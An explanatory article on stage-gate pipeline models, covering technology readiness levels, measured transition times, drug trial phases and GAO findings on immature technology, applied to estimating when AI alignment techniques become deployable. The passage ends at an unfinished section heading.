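# Stage-gate pipeline models: readiness-level transition times, drug attrition and the time until alignment techniques are deployable

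## What a stage-gate pipeline model contains

A stage-gate pipeline model estimates how long an idea takes to become a working product and how likely it is to get there. The modeller divides the path from idea to use into stages, then gives each stage a duration and a probability that a project gets through it. Space agencies, manufacturers and drug companies divide their work this way, and their records can be used to estimate these durations and probabilities. People who plan AI safety research have a similar concern, because they have promising methods at an early stage and want to know when any of them will be fit for use.

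### A small example

Suppose a company wants a paint that keeps barnacles off ships (all figures here are invented). It tests each candidate in a laboratory tank for one year, and half pass. Those paints then spend two years on steel panels in a harbour, where 40% of them pass. The remaining paints spend three years on the hull of a working ship, and 75% of them pass.

The chance that a new candidate makes it all the way is the product of the three percentages, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15%. A candidate that does make it takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years. If the company starts with a hundred candidates, this is what happens to them:

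| Stage | Duration | Candidates entering | Candidates passing | Candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tank | 1 year | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harbour panels | 2 years | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Working ship | 3 years | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Each of the three trials is a *stage*, a defined portion of the path from idea to use during which the company gathers one kind of evidence. Each stage ends at a *gate*, where the company decides, on criteria stated beforehand, whether a project goes on, goes back or stops. The *transition probability* of a stage is the share of projects in it that go on to the next one (here 50%, 40% and 75%). The *transition time* is the calendar time a project takes to move from one stage to the next. *Attrition* is the loss of projects along the pipeline, counted stage by stage (here 50, then 30, then 5).

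Candidates that fail early take up little time. The 85 failed paints spend an average of two years in the pipeline, because most of them fail in the tank, while each of the 15 successes takes six years.

Multiplying the percentages doesn't assume that the stages are independent, so long as each percentage is a share of the projects that reached that stage. The 75% describes paints that have already survived tests in a tank and a harbour, and a paint taken straight from the chemist's bench would presumably do much worse on a ship. The main risks are that the calculation applies percentages from old paints to a new one and assumes that a project either passes or is dropped at each gate.

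### Where the idea comes from

The practice goes back to NASA in the 1960s. In October 1965 the agency issued a directive on "phased project planning", with four phases: advanced studies, project definition, design, and development together with operations. According to *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, a history of the agency's administration, NASA had already been planning in phases. The directive's main purposes were to make planning more uniform and give senior managers at least one more point at which to intervene. The offices that ran NASA's programmes accepted the concept but disputed the details. The directive also left much unspecified, including how much time might pass between phases.

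Detailed guidance followed in August 1968. According to NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968), the phases were meant to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit themselves to a project. The ancestor of the pipeline model was therefore a tool for controlling commitments, and forecasting a date with such phases adds a second purpose.

The name "stage-gate" comes from Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor who studied how firms develop new products. According to his *The Stage-Gate Model*, he first used the term in print in 1988. Two years later, he presented the method to managers in *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990). In an interview, Sopheon's *Stage-Gate*, he traced the method to watching successful project teams at companies such as DuPont and United Technologies. *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (Cooper, 1994) ranked stage-gate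 systems as a second generation, after a first generation in the 1960s based on NASA's process. Both accounts can be true, because he could have learned from those teams and still seen his method as a successor to earlier processes.

Cooper's current version has a preliminary discovery period followed by five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and validation, and launch. He puts a gate before each stage, which is equivalent to putting one at the end of the previous stage. The reasoning is that spending rises from stage to stage, so a firm should risk small sums while it knows little and large ones once it has learned something.

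Two features of Cooper's gates complicate turning them into probabilities. First, a gate usually has four outcomes: go, kill, hold and recycle. A project on hold loses time without failing, and a recycled project repeats work, so neither fits the paint example, in which every candidate passes or fails on schedule. Second, senior managers judge both whether a project is ready and whether it is still worth the money. They may kill a good paint because the shipping market collapsed, for example, so a transition probability estimated from their decisions mixes technical failure with loss of commercial interest.

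Cooper also found a limit of the method when it is applied to research. He told Sopheon about a scientist who complained that the process was killing his project because it required a business case and he did not yet know what his substance was for. In response, Cooper drew up a separate version for technology development.

### The nine readiness levels

NASA produced a second tool, the technology readiness level scale, which describes maturity without organising the work. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* credits the first version, which had seven levels, to NASA researcher Stan Sadin in 1974. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and adopted the present nine-level scale in the 1990s. The scale was already a tool for handing over technology in 1988, when *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* (Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen) discussed the level a technology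 had to reach before NASA could transfer it effectively. The US Department of Defense and other agencies now use the scale too, and *Appendix VIII* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls it the most common systematic measure of whether a new technology is ready to go into a product.

A *technology readiness level* (TRL) is a number from 1, for basic principles observed and reported, to 9, for a system proven in operation. The definitions and examples in the table below come from NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's binding requirements for systems engineering. A breadboard is a rough build that demonstrates function without regard to shape or fit. A brassboard is a better build that uses as much of the final product as possible.

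| TRL | NASA's definition | What the evidence has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Peer-reviewed research behind the idea | A first paper with examples of the phenomenon and its equations |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | A described use, still speculative | Carbon nanotube composites for light, strong space structures |
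| 3 | Proof of concept of critical function and/or characteristics, by analysis and experiment | Laboratory results that bear out the key predictions | Sample solar cell assemblies in a preliminary thermal test |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | A rough build that works in the laboratory | A breadboard gyroscope that measures rotation about one axis |
| 5 | Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment | A better build, with realistic supporting parts, that performs in critical areas | One-metre mirrors tested at 30 kelvin for a planned six-metre telescope |
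| 6 | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Tests of a realistic prototype that deals with all critical problems of scale | Full-scale telescope mirrors and their support under launch vibration |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | A prototype that functions where the real system will work | The Mars Pathfinder rover |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | Passed tests of the finished product, in the form that will go into use | The Cassini and Galileo spacecraft before launch |
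| 9 | Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations | Results from a real mission | Cassini and the Hubble telescope in flight |

A level describes what someone has already demonstrated. A stage is the work between two neighbouring levels, so the nine levels make eight stages. The table gives success criteria for every level but includes no decision to stop a project and no durations. These have to come from the histories of actual projects. NASA likes to tell the story of the chevron nozzle, the saw-toothed rear edge that makes some jet engines quieter. It went from basic concept to use on commercial aircraft in about seven years, a rise that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric". Systematic measurements of the time between levels also exist, and they are a better guide than one success chosen by its own sponsors.

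Not every technology passes through all nine readiness levels. In *Technology Readiness Levels*, a white paper explaining each level, NASA official John Mankins (1995) noted that some technologies skip the level 6 demonstration and that projects had not always carried out level 7. He wrote that both steps are driven more by managers' need for confidence than by the needs of research. Every technology in a working system passes through levels 8 and 9 by definition. Mankins also held that an upgrade to a proven system does not inherit the system's level. A new engine for an existing launch vehicle, for example, starts at whatever level its own evidence supports.

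The wording of the levels also varies. NASA's web page *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines level 6 as a demonstration in an "operational" environment, where the binding document uses "relevant". A vacuum chamber on the ground can be a relevant environment for a spacecraft part, but the operational environment is space, so an assessor who followed the web page would record level 6 later, perhaps by years. Under NASA's rules the binding document takes precedence, but a researcher who compares dates across many projects can't be sure that every assessor followed it.

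### The clinical phases

Drug development is the other main source of numbers, and its stages are much closer to the textbook model. Before a company may test a new drug on people in the United States, it must submit its animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold. FDA's *Step 3* describes what follows as a fixed sequence.

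- Phase I asks how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what its immediate side effects are. It takes 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, and several months. Cancer drugs are an exception: researchers test those on patients from the start.
- Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and for further side effects, in up to several hundred people who have the disease. It lasts from several months to two years. These studies are too small to show whether the drug really benefits patients, and researchers use them largely to design the next trial.
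- Phase III is meant to settle whether the drug helps a specific population. It takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years, long enough for rarer side effects to appear.
- Regulatory review comes last. The company files a marketing application, for which it needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, and the regulator judges whether the evidence of benefit and safety justifies sale.

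A further Phase IV, with several thousand patients, monitors the drug after approval and so lies beyond the final gate.

The lengths in this list are for the studies alone. Transition times are longer because, between trials, a company has to analyse its results, design a new protocol and find new patients. The regulator can refuse at the beginning and at the end, but in between it is mostly the developer who decides whether to go on. A developer may stop because the drug failed or because the money is better spent elsewhere, which is the same mixture of readiness and value that Cooper describes.

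### Alignment techniques

An *alignment technique* is a method for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, or for finding out whether it does. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. After its initial training, a language model does little more than continue a text plausibly. To make it a useful assistant, developers have it write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then repeatedly adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Because the method relies on human judgment, it favours answers that look good when people can't tell whether they are good. Much current research aims at techniques that would still work in those cases.

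Someone who plans such research at an AI company, a foundation or a government institute has to choose today among techniques that may exist only as a proposal or as an experiment on a small model. Much of the choice depends on timing. If a technique needs six years and the systems it is meant for arrive in three, the planner has to speed up the work or back a faster technique. Otherwise, the developers would have to wait. The odds of success matter as much as timing. With the paint company's 15%, a planner who backs a single candidate has an 85% chance of ending up with nothing.

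These numbers are not available for alignment techniques, which have no official sequence of trials like the FDA's, so any stages for them have to be constructed. The available data are the times that aerospace and defence technologies took between readiness levels, and the durations and pass rates for drugs. The pipeline model also assumes that the chances of passing each gate stay fixed, that a project which has passed a gate stays past it, that future projects will resemble earlier ones, and that projects running in parallel fail for separate reasons. Using the model to estimate when an alignment technique will be deployable requires knowing which of its parts have been measured, which are assumed, and which of the measurements would still hold for a method of training AI models that developers replace every few months.

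## Measured times between technology readiness levels

The main record of transition times between readiness levels comes from a 1999 study for NASA's Langley Research Center. Peisen and four colleagues at the contractor SAIC interviewed NASA staff about 19 aeronautical technologies and worked out how many years each took to move from one level to the next. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) reprinted the whole table in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* and tested how well such numbers support forecasts. The technologies range from grooves cut into runways to the tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off on upright rotors and then tilts them forward to fly like a plane. The table gives times up to TRL 6 for all 19 technologies and times for all eight transitions for 12 of them.

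### NASA's nineteen technologies

The table below summarises the times in years. Half of the technologies took less time than the median, and half took more.

| Transition | Technologies | Median | Mean | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| TRL 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| TRL 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| TRL 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4 |
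| TRL 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 22 |
| TRL 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 0 | 8 |
| TRL 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 0 | 12 |
| TRL 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 11 |
| Whole path, TRL 1 to 9 | 12 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 3.4 | 47 |

The median time for each step was about a year. The means are all higher, and the gap is widest for the step from TRL 5 to 6 because the tiltrotor, which the military now flies as the V-22 Osprey, took 22 years to complete it. Leaving out the tiltrotor lowers the mean for that step from 2.5 years to 1.4 but leaves the median at one year.

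Adding the median times for each step underestimates the time for the whole path. The medians sum to 8.6 years, but the 12 technologies with complete histories took a median of 14.4 years to get from TRL 1 to TRL 9. Nine of the 12 spent at least four years on one step, but they were delayed at different steps, so the delays hardly affect the median of any single step. The means for each step do add up to the mean for the whole path, which is 16.3 years, or 13.5 without the tiltrotor.

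The tiltrotor also affects a finding about risk. El-Khoury and Kenley found that the standard deviation of the remaining time to TRL 9 was more than ten years at every level up to TRL 5, then fell to 5.6 years at TRL 6. They took this as support for GAO's advice to mature a technology to TRL 7 before developing a product around it. But without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at TRL 5 and 4.4 at TRL 6, so the sharp drop disappears. Uncertainty still shrinks as a technology advances because fewer steps remain, but the data for these 12 technologies don't show that it shrinks suddenly at a particular level.

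Individual entries in the table may be unreliable because the interviewees were recalling events that were sometimes decades old. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, Peisen's team smoothed the figures when people couldn't remember the exact times, and some entries are accurate only to the year, though the team didn't mark which. The table lists exactly 1.9 years for each of the eight steps of a graphite-fibre bushing for jet engines, which looks like a total of about 15 years divided by eight.

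The starting date was also unclear. Pham (2023), in *An Uncertainty-Driven Risk Assessment Framework for Development of Advanced Aircraft Technologies*, a master's thesis from the University of California, Davis, recounts what NASA researchers told Peisen's team about the scale. Several could not tell TRLs 1 to 3 apart, and one comment was "Doesn't TRL 1 go back to Bernoulli?", referring to the 18th-century scientist whose work on fluids engineers still use to explain lift. An interviewee who counts from a textbook principle will report a much longer time than one who counts from a research proposal, even for similar work.

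### Skewed times

Most transitions between readiness levels are short, but a few take very long. El-Khoury and Kenley credit Dubos and Saleh, who modelled spacecraft schedules, with the finding that transition times are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A transition is therefore as likely to take more than three times the median duration as less than a third of it.

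In a lognormal distribution the mean exceeds the median by a fixed factor. If the median is *m* and the logarithms of the times have standard deviation *σ*, then

mean = *m* × e^(*σ*²/2)

The step from TRL 1 to 2 in the NASA data fits a lognormal distribution well. Its median is 1 year and its *σ* is about 0.9, which implies a mean of about 1.5 years; the actual mean is 1.46. About two-thirds of the technologies should fall within a factor of 2.5 of the median, between roughly five months and two and a half years, and 14 of the 19 do. Nineteen values are too few to tell a lognormal distribution from other skewed ones, and El-Khoury and Kenley didn't rely on it for their estimates. They did take logarithms for part of their analysis, so they had to replace the zeros in the table, since zero has no logarithm. They assumed that a step with no duration had overlapped with the one before, and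 moved a fifth of the earlier step's time into it.

They recommend the median as the typical time because a single extreme case barely moves it. The median is itself uncertain in a sample this small. One method they describe sorts the 19 values and takes the fifth and fifteenth as the limits of a 95% confidence interval. For the step from TRL 5 to 6, the interval runs from half a year to two years, so the median of one year could be too high or too low by a factor of two. They prefer the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many new samples from the original values, allowing repeats, and records how much the median varies between samples. This gave narrower intervals for nearly every step.

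### Whether early speed predicts later speed

El-Khoury and Kenley checked whether a project that moves quickly through its first few levels also tends to move quickly through the rest. They correlated the logarithms of the times for each pair of steps. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

The times for the first three steps, from TRL 1 to TRL 4, correlate with one another at 0.66 to 0.91. The time from TRL 4 to 5 correlates at about 0.65 with the times for the two steps before it, but at only 0.31 with the time for the first. So a technology that moves quickly at the start tends to keep moving quickly until about TRL 5. This pattern breaks down after TRL 6. The times from TRL 6 to 7 and from TRL 7 to 8 correlate with those for the first three steps at −0.26 to 0.11, which is indistinguishable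 from zero in a sample of 12.

The last step is an exception. Its time correlates with that of the first step at −0.61, which would mean that technologies that are slow through the first step tend to be quick through the last. There is no obvious reason for this. El-Khoury and Kenley compared 28 pairs of steps, and with so few technologies one or two correlations of that size would turn up by chance.

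One suggested explanation is that the pattern breaks because technologies change hands after TRL 6. Until then, researchers work in a laboratory. Afterwards, another organisation with its own budget and priorities develops an operational system. This is plausible, and it means that the research team's speed is a poor predictor of the next organisation's speed.

The strong correlation among the early steps may be partly an artefact of the interviews. In 13 of the 19 technologies, the step from TRL 2 to 3 has exactly the same duration as the step from TRL 3 to 4. Researchers who couldn't tell the lowest levels apart may well have remembered one period of early work, which they or the interviewers then split into equal parts, and this would make the two durations correlate perfectly in those cases.

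El-Khoury and Kenley also tested whether forecasters could use these patterns. They compared about a dozen methods, fitting them to some of the technologies and testing them on others. Each method forecast the times of a technology's last seven steps from the time of its first, then the last six from the first two, and so on, making 28 forecasts per technology. They combined the errors into a single score and repeated the test with different samples.

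The simplest methods always predicted the mean or median time for the step, regardless of the technology's own history. Others averaged the technology's previous steps, used the times of the most similar technology in the data, or relied on the statistical relations between steps. The best method overall was a bounded autoregression, which predicts each future step from the known ones and presumably limits how extreme a forecast can be. Its error score was 11.2, about 15% lower than the 13.2 for the median, the best of the simple methods.

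The gain from knowing a project's whole history is small and may not be real. The same method without the bounds was among the three worst. Most of the more elaborate methods were more accurate than the median in the early steps and less accurate in the later ones, where all the errors grew. El-Khoury and Kenley warn that the best method may have done well by chance on this sample, and recommend using the median until someone has tested the alternatives on more data.

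### Technologies that didn't make it

Peisen's team included only technologies that had reached TRL 6 or TRL 9. This creates *survivor bias*, the distortion that arises when data cover only successful projects. Suppose the paint company from the previous section had surveyed only the makers of its 15 successful paints. It would have learned correctly that the three trials take one, two and three years, but it would have wrongly concluded that every paint passes every trial, because the survey left out the 85 failures.

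The NASA table gives transition times without transition probabilities, so it can't show how many technologies stalled at TRL 3 for each one that reached TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge this limit but note that it let them avoid modelling budget cuts, cancellations and changed requirements. A forecast based on the table estimates how long a technology will take to reach a given level, assuming it does reach it.

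Survivor bias can distort the times too. Sponsors have more chances to cancel a slow project, and a project that was still unfinished in 1999 has no finishing time. Seven of the 19 technologies have no times after TRL 6, and the table doesn't show which of them had stopped for good and which were still progressing. If some were still moving slowly towards TRL 9, the later steps take longer than the 12 complete histories suggest. Nobody can estimate the size of this bias without records of the failed and unfinished projects.

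### Larger samples from the Army and the Energy Department

El-Khoury and Kenley's other dataset is much larger, covering 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between fiscal years 2005 and 2009. The times are projections from briefing charts, which show when the Army and its contractors expected to reach each level, and defence programmes often finish later than planned. El-Khoury and Kenley read the values off low-resolution graphs, so an entry can be wrong by half a year, which is a large error when a typical step in the NASA data takes a year. Most of the technologies have only one or two transitions, usually between TRL 3 and TRL 6, so researchers can't use them to follow a project along the scale.

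They used the Army data for a narrower question, whether each level marks a separate stretch of work. If the step from TRL 1 to 2 took almost no time, for example, then going from TRL 1 to 3 would take about as long as going from TRL 2 to 3, and level 2 would add nothing to a schedule. They randomly varied the planned times, in line with how far defence projects had historically strayed from their schedules. The levels were distinguishable in all eight comparisons, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of so clear a difference arising by accident. Because the times were planned, this shows that Army planners set aside a noticeable amount of time for each level, but not how long the work took.

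Actual dates exist for a set of nuclear technologies. After the Cold War, the US Department of Energy had to stabilise radioactive material left over from weapons production, and it assessed the methods for doing this as they developed. In *It's All Rocket Science*, Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) compiled 27 assessments of 25 of these technologies and the dates they went into operation, then examined whether nuclear technologies had taken as long to mature as NASA's.

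The department didn't use readiness levels at the time. It scored several aspects of each technology, such as the process and the equipment, from 10 for a problem without an identified solution to 0 for something already in use. Crépin and colleagues converted these scores into readiness levels, although the definitions didn't match well in the middle of the scale. They devised 33 ways of doing this and chose one after several rounds of elimination. With that conversion, the times from TRL 5 to 7 and from TRL 6 to 7 were statistically indistinguishable from NASA's, and they concluded that development timelines in the two fields are the same.

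The match with NASA's times isn't independent confirmation, because closeness to those times was one of the criteria for choosing a conversion. The samples are also small, so the tests could easily miss a real difference. Crépin and colleagues note that a high score on their tests means only that the data don't rule out a common source. The comparison covers two late transitions but not the last two levels, because each nuclear technology went into service as a one-off prototype and never passed TRL 7. It still shows that nuclear and aerospace projects took times of the same order, a few years at most, to get from a component test to a working prototype.

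### Individual histories and newer data

The table below gives the histories of three individual technologies, with times in years, to show what the averages leave out. The GPS history is from the slides for a talk by Crépin and colleagues, with figures from a 2008 paper by Smoker and Smith. The histories of the geared turbofan and terrain-relative navigation are from Pham. The geared turbofan is a jet engine with a gearbox that lets the fan turn more slowly than the turbine driving it. Terrain-relative navigation guides a spacecraft to its landing site by comparing camera images with a map, and its dates come from NASA's guide to assessing readiness.

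| Transition | GPS | Geared turbofan | Terrain-relative navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 1 to 2 | 6.0 | 5 | 15 |
| TRL 2 to 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| TRL 3 to 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| TRL 4 to 5 | 2.0 | 3 | 6 |
| TRL 5 to 6 | 2.2 | 6 | 2 |
| TRL 6 to 7 | 3.3 | 7 | 0 |
| TRL 7 to 8 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
| TRL 8 to 9 | 1.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 22.7 | 28 | 32 |

GPS began when researchers tracking Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, found that they could work out its orbit from the shift in its radio signal. One of them realised that someone who knew the orbit could also work out their own position on the ground. The history ends with a full constellation of 24 satellites. Its length is given as 22.7 years, and only two of the 12 complete histories in the NASA data are longer. The figure seems too low, because Sputnik flew in 1957 and GPS reached full operational capability in 1995, almost 38 years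 later. Crépin and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the 22.7 years are best treated as a rough minimum.

Terrain-relative navigation has the best-documented dates, since NASA ties nearly every level to a published paper, a test or a mission. Engineers explored the idea in a 1989 study for a Mars mission. It reached TRL 2 only in 2004, when a team formulated the concept in response to a NASA call for mission proposals. NASA used it to land a rover on Mars in 2021. Nearly half of those 32 years passed before anyone specified what the technology should do. This kind of delay has little to do with technical difficulty and can't be predicted from the transition times of other technologies.

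These three technologies took much longer than the typical one in Peisen's data, but people choose technologies to trace because they are famous or instructive, and only trace those that succeeded. Totals of 20 to 40 years do occur, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often.

Pham's thesis also gives newer transition times for 20 aircraft propulsion technologies. Some come from Peisen's study, and Pham updated the unfinished histories among them, which can recover some of the slow projects that a survey taken in 1999 would have missed. The other histories come from published milestones, which Pham matched to NASA's definitions of the levels, so they depend less on memory.

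Pham used these histories to simulate 10,000 sets of transition times. The estimates are longer than Peisen's medians at every step. They rise from 1.6 years for TRL 1 to 2 up to 5.0 years for TRL 5 to 6, then range from 2.2 to 3.9 years for the later steps. The total is 22.4 years. As a check, Pham compared the estimate for TRL 8 to 9, 3.9 ± 1.3 years, with the geared turbofan, which took about three years.

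Propulsion is only one field, and engines may take longer than runway grooves, so the difference doesn't prove that aircraft technology has slowed down. Pham also drew the simulated times from normal distributions, which are symmetrical and lack the long tail of the real histories. The middle of a normal distribution is its mean, so the estimates are a poor match for Peisen's medians. The uncertainties also look artificial, because in all eight steps they are almost exactly a third of the estimate, which is unlikely if the spread comes from the histories themselves. Pham's longer times are a reason to treat one year per step as optimistic for a complex technology, but the error margins are too uniform to rely on.

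## Cost and schedule growth in programmes that start with immature technology

Organisations often commit to a programme before its technologies have matured. The US Department of Defense, for example, may commit to a new helicopter while some of its sensors are still laboratory experiments, and leave the helicopter's developers to finish them. In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), GAO recommended that the department commit to developing and producing a weapon only once its key technologies had reached a level comparable to TRL 7, which requires a prototype that works in an operational environment.

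GAO cited industry experts who estimated that solving a technical problem before product development costs about a tenth as much as solving it afterwards. In a laboratory, a small team can learn from a failed test. Once a product is in development, a failed test can hold up the large engineering workforce that is designing it and preparing to manufacture it. The defence budget process made it harder to solve problems early, because a programme needs money planned for the next six years. A manager who asks for one more year to mature a sensor may lose the funding for the following phase, so it can be safer for the manager to go ahead and hope that the sensor works.

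The TRL 7 threshold came from existing practice. The Air Force Research Laboratory regarded TRL 6 as an acceptable risk at the launch of a weapon programme, and TRL 7 as acceptable when the programme moved to engineering and manufacturing development, the nearest equivalent to the start of a commercial product's development. Most of the leading companies GAO visited required the equivalent of TRL 8. Developers of space technology generally accepted TRL 6, the highest level they could reach without going to space. GAO didn't calculate how overruns change from one level to the next. Officials who used the scale told GAO that a programme with a generous schedule could sometimes accept a lower level.

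### The cases GAO compared

GAO studied 23 technologies. Nineteen belonged to five weapon programmes, and the other four came from Ford and from the satellite manufacturer Hughes. The managers of each technology judged which readiness level it had reached when it entered the product's design. The answers ranged from TRL 2 to TRL 9. Four products were far enough along to compare with their original cost and schedule estimates:

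| Product | TRL of the technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT, an Army anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

BAT was a small guided weapon that located tanks by their sound. When the Army launched the programme, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army didn't build a prototype of it for more than six years. Ford, by contrast, worked on voice-activated controls for over ten years before allowing them into the development of a new Jaguar.

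Both products with immature technology in the table are weapons, and both with mature technology are commercial. Four products are too few to separate the effect of maturity from the many other differences between the Army and a car manufacturer, such as how each sets requirements and who controls its budget.

Weapon programmes that began with mature technology would make a better comparison. GAO had two examples, the Virginia-class submarine and the Marine Corps' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, and both had stayed within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. The submarine's new periscope used sensors on a mast instead of sliding tubes. The Navy tested it at sea in 1992 and 1993, and only made it a requirement for the submarine in 1995. But both programmes were still at an early stage in 1999, when there had been little time for costs to grow. Although the amphibious vehicle's components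 were mature, later tests showed that the complete vehicle was unreliable, its costs rose, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

GAO's choice of cases also favoured a strong result. It picked companies known for developing advanced products quickly, and a mix of weapon programmes that had and hadn't run into problems. This is a reasonable way to learn what successful organisations do, but it can exaggerate the link between maturity and success across all programmes. The managers also rated the technologies in retrospect, and those whose projects had gone badly may have remembered the technology as less mature than it had seemed at the time.

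The most informative comparison is within the Comanche programme. The Army launched it with an engine and a rotor at TRL 5 and three other technologies at TRL 3: an infrared sensor, a helmet-mounted display and an integrated electronics system. About ten years later, neither the infrared sensor nor the electronics had got past TRL 5, and problems with them had added to the programme's cost and delays. The engine and rotor had fewer problems and contributed little to the overruns. All five technologies had the same customer and budget changes, so these can't explain the difference. But the electronics may have been harder to develop than the rotor, and the judgement of what caused the delays rests largely on what programme officials told GAO.

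### Programmes that still start early

The Defense Department generally agreed with the recommendation in 1999, but many of its programmes still start below the recommended level. The department created the "middle tier of acquisition" pathway to prototype or field new systems within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this pathway between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, some of them at TRL 3 or 4. GAO counted a technology as mature at TRL 7, or at TRL 6 for satellites.

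The true share may be higher than 45%, because 11 programmes started without identifying their critical technologies, the new ones on which the system depends, so they could not assess whether those technologies were mature. The Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle entered the pathway in 2018, but the programme only named its critical technologies seven years later, and several proved immature. The count also leaves out most of the department's spending, since the 23 largest programmes now on the pathway account for at least $49 billion of a portfolio of more than $2.4 trillion.

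Few of the programmes that started with immature technology have since matured it. GAO found that seven of the eight still on the rapid pathway had technologies that needed further development before the system could be fielded. Two hypersonic missile programmes have delayed leaving the pathway by at least a year. A programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber now expects to deliver an initial capability 14 years after it began. A year earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) also found that programmes were using the rapid pathway to work on immature technologies. None of the seven former rapid-pathway programmes in that assessment was ready for production or fielding, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

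GAO contrasts these cases with the success of the F-15EX, a fighter that entered the pathway with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. Its designers had decades of experience with the airframe and its manufacturer had a working production line, so it would probably have been quicker to field than a hypersonic missile even if one or two of its technologies had been less mature.

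Programmes start with immature technology for much the same reason as in 1999. At that time the department typically paid its laboratories to develop a technology only as far as TRL 5, while weapon programmes could get much larger budgets, so the practical way to fund an immature technology was to put it into a weapon. In 2026 GAO again found that large programmes had no other way to mature their technologies and had mostly used the rapid pathway to do it. Under department policy the pathway isn't for programmes focused mainly on technology development, but programmes can enter it with immature technologies. GAO recommended that large programmes on the pathway either start with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, and GAO listed the recommendation as open when it published the assessment in July 2026.

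### Schedule slippage in 28 NASA programmes

The cases so far show that programmes with immature technology often overrun, but not how much the overrun changes with each readiness level. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) tried to measure this in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, with data on 28 NASA programmes that Lee and Thomas had used to study cost growth. They compared each programme's first estimated length with its final length. A programme planned for four years that took six had a slippage of 50%.

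They also needed a single readiness level for each programme at its start, but a spacecraft has many components at different levels. They averaged the components' levels, weighted by each component's share of the cost, and rounded down to a whole number. This averaging is open to objection because the levels are ranks, not quantities. The table shows the average slippage at each level and two curves that Dubos and colleagues fitted to the data, one for the average and one for the worst case.

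| TRL at start | Average slippage | Fitted average | Fitted worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | about 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | about 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | about 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | about 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | about 21% |

The curve for the average is an exponential:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

Under this formula, each additional level at the start reduces the expected slippage by about 43%. Dubos and colleagues chose an exponential in advance because they wanted a simple curve that falls as readiness rises and flattens at higher levels. Average slippage falls from 57% at TRL 5 to 20% at TRL 6, then hardly changes at TRL 7. A model with one constant for programmes that start below TRL 6 and another for the rest would fit the five averages almost as well. The data therefore support waiting until TRL 6 but don't show a further gain from waiting until TRL 7.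 This is consistent with the lower threshold that developers use for space technology.

Average schedule growth is of limited use to a planner because outcomes vary widely. At every starting level, including TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule, but a programme that started at TRL 4 could take around three times as long as planned. A programme with an initial estimate of three years would take a little over five years on average if it started at TRL 4, though anything from three to nine years would be consistent with past programmes. If it started at TRL 7, it would take about three and a half years on average and just over four at worst.

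Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some programmes starting at TRL 4 and 5 finished on time. They suspected that the managers had allowed extra time in the original estimate, but couldn't check this with their data. If they were right, slippage partly measures how cautious the first estimate was, and a manager can avoid it by promising a later date, without improving the technology.

Dubos and colleagues recommend that managers of programmes starting at TRL 6 allow 43% extra time to have an 80% chance of finishing on schedule. They assume that slippage follows a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation as a quarter of the range between the best and worst programmes. That rule suits samples of about 30, but they had only about six programmes per level, and the range of a sample that small is typically about two and a half standard deviations. Correcting for this would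 raise the margin to about 51%. Their calculation also starts from the curve's average slippage of 29% rather than the 20% they observed, and using the observed figure as well would bring the margin back to about 42%. The recommended margin may therefore be about right, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

### Conrow's reanalysis

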